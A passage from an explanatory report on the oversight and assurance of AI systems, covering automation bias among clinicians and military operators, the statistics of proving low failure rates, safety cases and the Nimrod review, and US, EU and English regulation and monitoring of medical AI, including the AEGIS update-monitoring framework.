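Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent, which would make distrust far more common than deference. These figures probably overstate distrust. The researchers counted anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer already matched the advice. They acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

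### Which remedies work

Some of the best evidence supports using a second system to help reviewers check the first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the advice, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

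The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. It may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had planted the errors and the other models had no particular reason to share them. Language models often share real mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. A check that uses other data, such as a new blood test or a recent photograph of a target, should be less likely to repeat a mistake than another model reading the same text.

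Reviewers who read the case before seeing the AI's output can compare it with their own opinion. Participants in the aircraft experiments always answered first, which may be one reason they followed wrong advice less often than the radiologists did, though the tasks were too different to be sure. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. That supports using AI in either order, but better average scores don't show which order helps physicians catch more of the AI's errors. Reading first also uses some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

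Telling people how reliable a system is has had mixed results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians in one chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. By contrast, West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. But what they were told had no connection with whether the advice was correct, so relying on it could not improve their accuracy.

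A warning that the system may be wrong about a particular case should help reviewers more than knowing the system's general reputation. One way to give such a warning is selective prediction, in which the system gives no output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found an overall benefit but also more missed cases. Clinicians may take a blank as reassurance, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done, so the system should display a clear notice that it has not assessed the case.

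Explanations are a weaker safeguard than they appear, and a fluent one can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (also described in *AI Consilium*), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them images of what the model had relied on did not remove the effect. DHInsights (2026) reported that in a study of skin lesions, published in *Nature Medicine* in August, explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

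A hospital can measure directly what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting test errors. Airport security already does this with software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a bag and records whether the screener stops the bag. If 2 per cent of cases contain an error, a hospital would need about 5,000 cases to observe 100 real errors, and someone would have to identify them all. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate of 70 per cent to within about 9 percentage points. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and staff must remove them before they can affect treatment.

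Whether planting errors makes reviewers better is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with wrong AI advice, and "diagnostic time-outs" when the advice conflicts with what staff see at the bedside. These are proposals rather than results. A forced delay seems worthwhile when reviewers can use it to get new information, but not if they only reread the same record.

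### When there is no time to review

None of these remedies works if the reviewer has only seconds. The operator of a Patriot battery in automatic mode can stop an engagement, but can't investigate the track and consult a colleague in time to intercept a real missile. The useful human decisions come earlier, when officers choose the area the battery covers, the criteria for calling a track hostile and the conditions for using automatic mode.

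Officers making those choices can weigh information that an operator has no time to consider. Suppose friendly aircraft cross a battery's area 10,000 times for every enemy missile. If a system recognises every missile but misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 10,000, half the tracks it labels hostile will be friendly aircraft. Officers can work this out the day before and keep the battery in manual mode until there is a warning of missile fire. They accept a greater risk of reacting too late to a missile in order to fire on fewer friendly aircraft.

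Implanted defibrillators work similarly in medicine, delivering a shock within seconds of detecting a dangerous heart rhythm. A cardiologist sets the heart rate that triggers a shock, often months earlier, and can examine the device's records afterwards and change the setting.

Early decisions can only cover situations that people foresaw, and a mistake in them affects every later case. The British Tornado was lost in 2003 partly because of overly broad criteria that people had set well before the aircraft appeared on the screen. Conditions also change. Automatic mode may suit the first night of a war, when missiles are likely, and be far too dangerous a week later, when nearly every track is friendly. Someone has to be responsible for noticing that change and have the authority to switch the battery to manual.

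## How much evidence a safety claim needs

If reviewers miss errors or have no time to look for them, safety depends on how rarely the system itself fails. Rare failures are hard to measure because a tester may run a system for weeks without seeing one, so a few hundred cases without a failure are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails in an unknown share *p* of cases, and a tester runs it on *n* independent cases without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean run very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent, which gives a simple rule:

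(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles 1,000 test cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that.

A hospital needs tens of thousands of cases to show that a system fails in fewer than 1 case in 10,000, and more if any failures occur.

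| Failures during the test | Cases needed | Days at 200 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 235 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 315 |

For Doctronic's automated refills in Utah, the required number is only 250 per group of drugs. Even if none of the 250 was harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful refills would be 1.2 per cent. The real rate is probably much lower, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the list of permitted drugs.

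A good system can also fail a strict test. One that fails once in 100,000 cases is ten times better than the target in the table, but it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 cases. Testers who see a failure may then want to extend the test to 47,000 cases and allow one failure. If they extend it only after seeing a failure, the probability of passing a system that fails once in 10,000 cases rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent. They should therefore decide on the number of cases and the permitted failures before they start.

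### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Two 1993 papers applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft, whose critical equipment was supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describes a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

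Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if an observer knows only that a system has run for a period *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further period *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year, and about a 9 per cent chance of running for ten more. If testers can run a system for only 1,000 hours but want even odds that it will run for a million without failing, they essentially have to believe that it will before they start testing.

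The problem remains even when testers fix the faults they find. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to appear, and fixing each of them improves reliability less.

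Littlewood and Strigini also examined other kinds of evidence. If a developer's last eight products all met the requirement, their formula gives a 90 per cent chance that the ninth will, which is far too low for an aircraft. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Two teams can write separate versions of a program so that one works when the other fails, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as different language models do. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim, but not one strong enough for the most demanding requirements.

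Some readers took this to mean that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit, because the lowest rate that can be demonstrated depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect. They noted that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. But longer tests leave other doubts, such as whether the simulation is trustworthy and whether testers judge the results correctly.

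Engineers still disagree about what to do with this argument. Some want to stop attaching probabilities to software failure, while others have used the argument to defend certifying software on the grounds that its developers followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini replied that practices can be judged better or worse only by how often the resulting systems fail. That seems right, since a regulator who approves a system accepts some failure rate, even if nobody writes it down.

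Most hospital software doesn't have to meet the standard for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that human surgeons make errors fairly often, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk. Hospital software is also quick to test. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, if a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The limit is the number of real patients with known outcomes, which faster computers can't increase. A large hospital can collect 30,000 such cases, but an air-defence crew will never observe 30,000 real missile attacks.

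### When the assumptions fail

The 3/*n* rule depends on four assumptions: the test cases are independent, they resemble the cases the system will handle in use, the tester recognises every failure, and the system stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains why all four are harder to justify for a language model than for traditional software.

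The cases in a test are often not independent. A test with 30,000 sepsis scores might cover only 1,500 patients, with 20 scores each. If the software gets all 20 scores wrong whenever it misjudges a patient, the test contains only 1,500 independent cases, and finding no errors bounds the failure rate at 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 10,000. Missed failures also weaken the result. If reviewers notice only 40 per cent of errors, as the deferential reviewer in the earlier example did, the hospital needs 75,000 cases with no detected errors, instead of 30,000, to support the 1 in 10,000 bound.

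A system's failure rate can change when the mix of cases changes, which is called distribution shift, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a system fails once in 20,000 cases for most patients, but once in 100 for transplant patients, whose drugs can hide the signs of infection. The overall failure rate is about 0.7 in 10,000 in a hospital where transplant patients make up 0.2 per cent of cases, and 5.5 in 10,000 in a transplant centre where they make up 5 per cent. Zhao gives a similar example for language models. GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another, so its reliability for a particular user depends greatly on which kind they ask.

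An adversary can greatly raise the failure rate by choosing the inputs. A particular paint pattern might make target identification software mistake a tank for a lorry, yet be so unusual that no random test would include it. An opponent who discovered the pattern would paint it on every tank, which could raise the failure rate from less than 1 in 10,000 to almost 100 per cent.

Zhao treats security as a separate argument from reliability. He cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. By his illustrative calculation, fixing 100 such faults would prevent only one failure every 50 years. A developer could sensibly leave them unfixed if the software faced only ordinary use, but an attacker needs to find only one. Testers who expect an attack should search deliberately for inputs that make the system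 fail, and report how much skill and time the search took. A search that finds nothing gives some evidence of how hard the system is to defeat, but it doesn't measure a failure rate.

Software updates weaken earlier evidence because a bad change can make a system worse by any amount. If a supplier updates its software every 90 days, a hospital with 200 cases a day sees only 18,000 cases per version, and the best bound it can reach on the failure rate is 1 in 6,000. The hospital may also not know when to restart its count. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that outside companies maintain many of the models behind AI applications and may change them without notice.

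A hospital can recover some of this evidence by storing its test cases and running each new version of the software on them, which may take only hours. This works if the stored cases still resemble those of current patients and the supplier has not used them to tune the software. If the system writes text, someone also has to judge the new answers.

### What goes into a safety case

Statistics can't show whether these assumptions hold in a particular hospital or army. A safety case combines the test results with the reasons to believe they apply there. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965. Other industries have since adopted it, and England's health service uses a version for clinical software.

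The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. It has to be explicit because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out, no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The context is the setting in which the claim is supposed to hold. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that people can check separately. The evidence is test results, records and other documents. Engineers call a reason to doubt any of this a defeater. If they can't remove a doubt, they record it so that whoever approves the system knows what risk remains.

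Suppose a hospital wants to introduce software that alerts nurses to possible sepsis. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Using the alert does not delay treatment for patients with sepsis |
| Context | Version 2.1, on the adult general wards of one hospital, with a fixed alert threshold |
| Argument | The alert could delay treatment in three ways, and the hospital has each of them under control |
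| Evidence | Test results, audits and ward procedures for all three |
| Unresolved doubts | The tests included few transplant patients |

The software could cause delay in three different ways, and each needs its own smaller claim. Nurses might be reassured when the software misses a patient and gives no alert. False alarms might keep nurses away from other patients. Or the software might stop receiving blood results without anyone noticing.

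The claim is that when the software misses patients, nurses still get them treated in time. To test this, the hospital runs the software for a year without showing staff the alerts. The software misses 300 patients with sepsis, but the nurses' routine checks pick up all 300 within the hospital's time limit. By the 3/*n* rule, nurses would pick up fewer than 1 per cent of such patients late. This looks like strong evidence because it comes from the right wards and from the patients the software missed.

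But it depends on nurses checking patients just as carefully once they can see the alerts. During the trial, the nurses never saw any alerts, so a missing alert couldn't reassure them. Once the software is in use, they may put off checking a patient it hasn't flagged, much as the breast-screening readers seem to have become less careful with unmarked images. If even 10 per cent of missed patients were treated late as a result, that would be 30 people a year. The smaller claim would then be false, and so would the main claim, which needs all three smaller claims to hold.

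A larger trial of the same kind, with 3,000 missed patients, would only measure more precisely how nurses behave without alerts. The hospital could instead show the alerts on half its wards, chosen at random, and compare how quickly missed patients get treatment. With a little over 100 missed patients in each half, this comparison would probably detect a rise in late treatment from 1 to 10 per cent.

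According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), people who find a doubt like this can disprove it, reduce it by changing the system, or accept it as a remaining risk. If the doubt is significant and they can't remove or reduce it, the safety case has failed. Here the hospital might reduce the risk by requiring nurses to do routine checks at set times, whether or not there is an alert. It would then have to show that this works.

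### Adapting safety cases to AI

Experts disagree about how much the traditional method has to change for AI. Lee and colleagues argue that this method relies on a precise specification, known ways of failing and stable behaviour, but developers often discover what a modern AI model can do only after training it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against, so a safety case may have to show that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. The researchers offer reusable templates for problems like these, including one for updates, and illustrate the approach with software that a government uses to evaluate tenders.

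Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have neglected traditional methods that would still work. They say developers too often write the safety case at the end, to justify releasing a model whose tests revealed no serious problem. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case for it. The sepsis example supports this. If someone had asked during planning whether a missing alert might reassure nurses, the hospital could have designed a better trial and saved a year.

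The two papers conflict less over a sepsis alert than over a general-purpose model. A hospital can list most of the ways an alert might delay treatment, so the traditional method suits the alert fairly well. Nobody can make a comparable list for a model that will answer almost any question, so its safety case has to rely more on limiting what the model may do and monitoring it in use.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader approach for both kinds of system, in which a safety case is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers privacy and fairness alongside physical safety. An integrated case connects the technical evidence to the social and ethical side of the system, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, such as matching effort to risk. In the sepsis example, balance would mean checking whether the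 alert delays treatment for any group of patients, such as those who speak little English. This makes the case longer, but an unchanged average can easily hide harm to a small group.

All three papers are mainly about how to build a safety case. They don't show that organisations with better safety cases have fewer accidents. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone collects such evidence, even for methods that engineers have used for decades.

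### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 but missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

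Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. BAE Systems left many hazards open, meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the company meant to provide independent advice, supported the work without checking it properly.

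Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but engineers had modified the aircraft during that time, so the earlier flights had the same weakness as test results from before a software update. The air-to-air refuelling equipment they added contributed to the danger.

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases more broadly, saying that many were too long and hard to understand. He said organisations often paid outside consultants to write them without involving the people who operated the equipment. He wanted shorter documents and suggested renaming them "risk cases" to encourage people to look for danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry rejected that idea. They use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made.

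Critics have raised similar objections to safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have a harmful effect on how developers think and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* describes a wider disagreement among experts. Sceptics expect safety cases to be costly, provide false assurance and have little effect on less responsible companies. Supporters think writing down the reasoning makes researchers confront assumptions and rare failures that ordinary tests might miss.

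The criticism about bias is strong, because someone assigned to argue that a system is safe has a reason to stop looking once the argument seems complete. But the people responsible for the Nimrod would probably have believed it was safe even without a safety case, and the document at least let Haddon-Cave trace who had assumed what. The practical question is whether anything can expose such an assumption before an accident.

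### Three ways to make a safety case harder to fool

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for improving safety cases, describes competent outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but notes that they usually arrive towards the end of a project. By then the developer has spent the money and wants approval. The Nimrod case also shows that appointing an independent adviser isn't enough. The reviewer needs the original data, time to examine it and the power to delay the system, and shouldn't lose future work for using that power.

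A second remedy is to write down the case against the system. *Assurance 2.0* recommends recording every doubt and how the developers dealt with it. It also describes a counter-case, a full argument that the main claim is false. Someone writing one for the sepsis alert would try to show that it delays treatment, which would soon lead them to consider the patients it misses.

Looking for doubts can become a formality too. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), reviewers without a systematic method may find only the doubts they expect. The paper sets out the types that engineers have found before. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the possibility that personal bias has affected the case. Such lists should help reviewers avoid familiar mistakes but are less likely to reveal new ones. A hospital could also plant a false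 assumption in a draft and see whether the reviewers find it.

The third remedy is to keep checking the case while the system is in use. This matters particularly for AI because a model can become less accurate when the incoming data change, even though processor and memory use look normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*). Their review of 44 studies of how organisations monitor and document AI systems found that few connected monitoring with the people responsible and the evidence they rely on. A warning may therefore reach a technician who doesn't know which safety claim it undermines.

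A hospital can make that connection by giving every important assumption a measurement, a limit and a named person who can switch the system off. For the sepsis alert, staff could count how many of the roughly 25 patients it misses each month are treated late, and investigate if there are two or more. This rule would prompt an investigation in about 73 per cent of months if the true rate of late treatment had risen to 10 per cent, and in fewer than 3 per cent of months if the rate were still 1 per cent.

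## Checks on hospital AI before and after it is installed

Suppose a company has built triage software that flags possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Regulators set conditions for selling it. The hospital that buys it must then check what a regulator can't, such as whether it works on the hospital's own scanners and how the radiologists respond to its flags.

### Clearance in the United States

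US law treats this software as a medical device because it analyses a medical image to help with a diagnosis, so the company needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Most companies apply for 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that a product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

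The FDA has cleared other software that flags brain bleeds, so this company would probably apply for 510(k) clearance, which may not require a study on new patients. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that such applications can rely on bench testing, meaning tests away from patients. It reports that more than 1,500 AI devices had FDA clearance or authorisation by June 2026.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) covers the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only tests on past data. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, in which researchers enrol patients first and then record what happens. Companies may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries show, and most of today's devices are newer than those in this sample.

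Testing the software on past scans is a reasonable way to measure how many bleeds it detects, because experts can check each scan, but these tests can't show whether radiologists who use it treat patients sooner. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* explains that clearance applies only to a stated use, population and type of input. A new scanner or a change in the ward's routine may therefore require new tests.

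### Software that needs no clearance

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software must meet to be excluded.

| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse images or continuous signals | Uses a potassium result from the patient's record | Reads a CT scan or a heart trace |
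| Uses accepted medical information | Compares a patient's record with a clinical guideline | Uses genetic data with no established link to the diagnosis |
| Supports a clinician's decision | Ranks treatment options for a doctor | Gives a directive, or advises patients directly |
| Lets the clinician review the basis for the advice | Explains its data and method, with time to check | Supports an urgent decision |

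The brain-bleed software does not meet the first condition. A program that reads the radiologist's written findings and suggests next steps could meet all four conditions, in which case its maker could sell it without applying to the FDA.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and again on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation, which still fails the third condition. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic and one that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. A program that prompts immediate action by predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements remains under FDA oversight.

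Arnold & Porter (2026) pointed out in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". In practice the developer is the first to judge what qualifies, and has a commercial reason to be generous. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual for the agency to make such large changes without asking for public comment.

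The revision also removed automation bias and time pressure from the discussion of the third condition, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. But the FDA still considers time pressure under the fourth condition, where it excludes software for critical, time-sensitive tasks because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its output. A sepsis alert that calls a nurse to the bedside would probably still count as a device.

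This fourth condition is the weakest part of the exemption because it assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely on it too much. Flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had time to check it. The FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm, its data and its test results in plain language, and warn the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unusual. The warning is probably the most useful of these because it concerns the patient being treated. A hospital should not take "not a device" to mean "low risk", since the product may never have been tested by anyone outside the company.

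### Updating a cleared model

Makers of most medical AI lock the model once it has clearance, so it doesn't learn from new patients. Farhad Abtahi, a researcher who worked on *AEGIS*, told Newsbeast that every improvement requires retraining and validation. If each significant update also required a new FDA application, a company might put off improvements that would help patients.

A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid that delay. In it, the company describes which changes it wants to make, how it will test them and what risks they could create. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued its current guidance on such plans in August 2025.

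A plan for the brain-bleed software might let the company retrain the model on images from new scanners, provided the model still detects at least 93 per cent of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The company would need to submit a new application to train it to find skull fractures.

Comparing every version with the original, rather than with the version before it, prevents a gradual decline in sensitivity. If the plan allowed each version to be 1 percentage point less sensitive than the one before, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 93 to 83 per cent without breaking the rule.

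### Rules in the European Union

To sell the same software in the European Union, the company must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. For most AI devices, this requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Afdideh and colleagues write that a 510(k) application compares a device with an existing one, whereas assessment under the EU regulation is based on whether the benefits still outweigh the risks as evidence accumulates. The manufacturer has to keep collecting that evidence after the device goes on sale.

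The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including rules on training data quality, automatic logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. A medical device that uses AI and must be assessed by a notified body is automatically high-risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

Companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and set two new start dates for the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, migration and access to essential services. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

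Device makers lobbied to follow the Medical Device Regulation alone, and the European Parliament proposed a version of this. The final text kept devices under both that regulation and the AI Act, but it requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, which AI Act duties can be limited because device law already gives equal protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework.

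The Medical Device Regulation still applies to medical AI during the delay. But the Omnibus also confirms a grace period that could discourage improvements. A company that sells the first unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major updates afterwards.

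The EU also has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plan. The AI Act allows companies to document some changes in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues say it remains unclear which changes are substantial enough to need a new assessment. A company could give American hospitals a newer version than European hospitals get.

Outsiders can't easily tell which European devices use AI. According to a study described by Newsbeast, 386 of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database were for products that used AI, but the database gave enough information to identify only 28 of them.

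### Two safety cases in England

England's health service has two further standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each requires a list of hazards, a clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician.

For the brain-bleed software, the manufacturer's safety case might address small bleeds that the model tends to miss. The hospital's would have to consider how staff act on the results, for example if radiologists leave unflagged scans until the end of a shift. Having both is a strength of the English approach, because the manufacturer can't know how each hospital organises its work. But the Nimrod review is a reminder that safety cases only help if the people writing them are looking for danger.

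British device rules may also change. In September 2025 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which was to recommend a new regulatory framework in 2026.

### Tests in the hospital

American hospitals have guidance but no comparable pair of standards. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary recommendations with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations advise hospitals to set up a body to oversee AI, protect patients' data, tell patients when AI affects their care, check for bias, monitor quality, report safety problems confidentially and train staff.

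Before buying AI software, a hospital can ask the supplier how it performed in tests, what its known failures are and which groups of patients it is less accurate for. AHRQ, a US government agency that funds research on the quality of care, recommends this and suggests using the same criteria for every product. The hospital can also compare the supplier's figures with its own.

Local validation means testing the software on the hospital's own patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends it whenever the patients, equipment or way of working differ materially from those the developer used. To test software that detects brain bleeds, the hospital could run it on 2,000 past scans, perhaps 100 of which show a bleed. If the software flagged 90 of those 100, its true sensitivity could be from about 82 to 95 per cent. A test of this size would reveal a serious failure on the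 hospital's scanners, but it couldn't show whether the supplier's claim of 93 per cent was accurate.

Many US hospitals use predictive models without testing them on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. Among those using predictive models, 61 per cent had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to carry out these evaluations, so patients at poorer hospitals may be more likely to be treated with the help of a model that nobody has tested there. Practice may have improved since 2023, but the survey relied on the hospitals' own answers and didn't measure how good the evaluations were.

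The next step is silent running, in which the software processes new scans but staff do not see its outputs. This can find problems that a test on old records misses, such as scans arriving in the wrong format or results taking an hour to appear. A silent run showed that the Google mammography system needed a new threshold in Britain. As in the sepsis safety case, though, silent running can't show how staff will react to the flags.

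In a staged release, the hospital might turn the software on for one group of radiologists and extend it only if the scans it flags get read sooner and patients whose bleeds it misses don't wait longer. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes a similar practice for software in general, in which teams decide beforehand which measurements will allow a wider release and which will mean returning to the old version. Setting the limits first matters because people who have spent a year on a project may otherwise find reasons to accept a disappointing result.

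Updates should also be tested. *ClinGuard* (2026) and similar proposals would have hospitals log every version and be able to restore the previous one, which *ClinGuard* does with a central register. The developers of an AI agent that helps write medical records test each change on their full set of benchmark cases before release, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026).

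### AEGIS, a worked example of monitoring

Regulators require manufacturers to monitor their products but mostly don't specify which measurements should stop an update or trigger an investigation. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden developed AEGIS to turn those duties into exact rules. It assesses separately whether a new version is good enough to release and whether the version already in use is still safe.

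AEGIS uses three sets of data. The training set grows with each update. A "golden" set stays fixed and is used only for testing, so every version is tested on the same cases. The third set contains data from the newest patients. AEGIS first uses it to look for changes in the incoming data, then adds it to the training set for the next version.

Afdideh and colleagues tried this on a sepsis model, using records from two hospitals. The original model had a sensitivity of 72.3 per cent. The main rules for releasing a new version were as follows, with the strictest outcome checked first.

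| Decision | Main rule in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below the original |
| Conditional approval | The new patients' data differ moderately from earlier data |
| Approve | The version passes all these checks |

Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag. Conditional approval allows release with closer monitoring. A separate alarm warns that the version in use may be unsafe because its performance has fallen or the incoming data have changed drastically.

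The first five updates used more patients from the original hospital, and AEGIS approved them all. The sixth included patients from the second hospital, whose data differed enough that AEGIS approved it only conditionally. The seventh went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 70.2 per cent, 2.1 points below the original. For the tenth, the researchers deliberately corrupted 25,000 records. Sensitivity fell to 42.8 per cent, and AEGIS rejected the new version and issued an alarm about the old one.

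That combination is the most serious because the hospital has no good version to switch to and may have to stop using the software. After an approval with an alarm, the hospital should instead replace the old version, which may solve the problem.

The tenth version missed more than half of the sepsis cases, yet its AUC was 0.912, barely lower than the original's 0.922. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, regardless of where the alert threshold is set, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have seen little sign of the problem.

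Some of AEGIS's rules need more work. AEGIS approved the eighth version, although its sensitivity of 69.7 per cent was lower than the seventh's, while raising an alarm about the version in use. The researchers acknowledge that without the alarm component, the eighth version would have gone to clinical review under the rules. A problem with the old version does not seem a good reason to check its replacement less strictly.

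The limit on overall sensitivity could also miss failures in small groups of patients. If an update made the model overlook every sepsis case in a group that accounts for 2 per cent of cases, overall sensitivity would fall by about 1.4 points, just inside the 1.5-point limit. The researchers compared results by age and sex, but to notice such a failure among transplant patients, for example, a manufacturer would have to track them as a separate group.

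Most of these tests show only that the rules do what their designers intended, because the researchers created the problems themselves. For a more realistic test, they checked whether AEGIS could tell patients at the second hospital from those at the first. AEGIS compares 34 measurements, such as temperature, and its drift score is in effect the share whose distribution has changed significantly. It detected the change of hospital in every batch of 500 patients, but in only 11 per cent of batches of 200 and none of 100, because small batches rarely provide enough evidence of a change. An intensive care unit admitting four patients a day would need about four months to reach 500.

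AEGIS raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. But data from a different hospital never differed enough to trigger the drift part of the safety alarm, which is reserved for extreme changes. The drift score also can't detect a change in what the measurements mean. For instance, if a new drug lowered patients' temperatures, the same reading might indicate a different risk of sepsis.

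The second trial used software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, with real differences between groups of patients. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because they did worse on the golden set than an earlier release. One of them had the highest score of any version on its newest batch of patients. That batch may have been easier. But although a fixed test set prevents gradual decline, it can also favour a version that suits earlier patients if the hospital's patients have changed.

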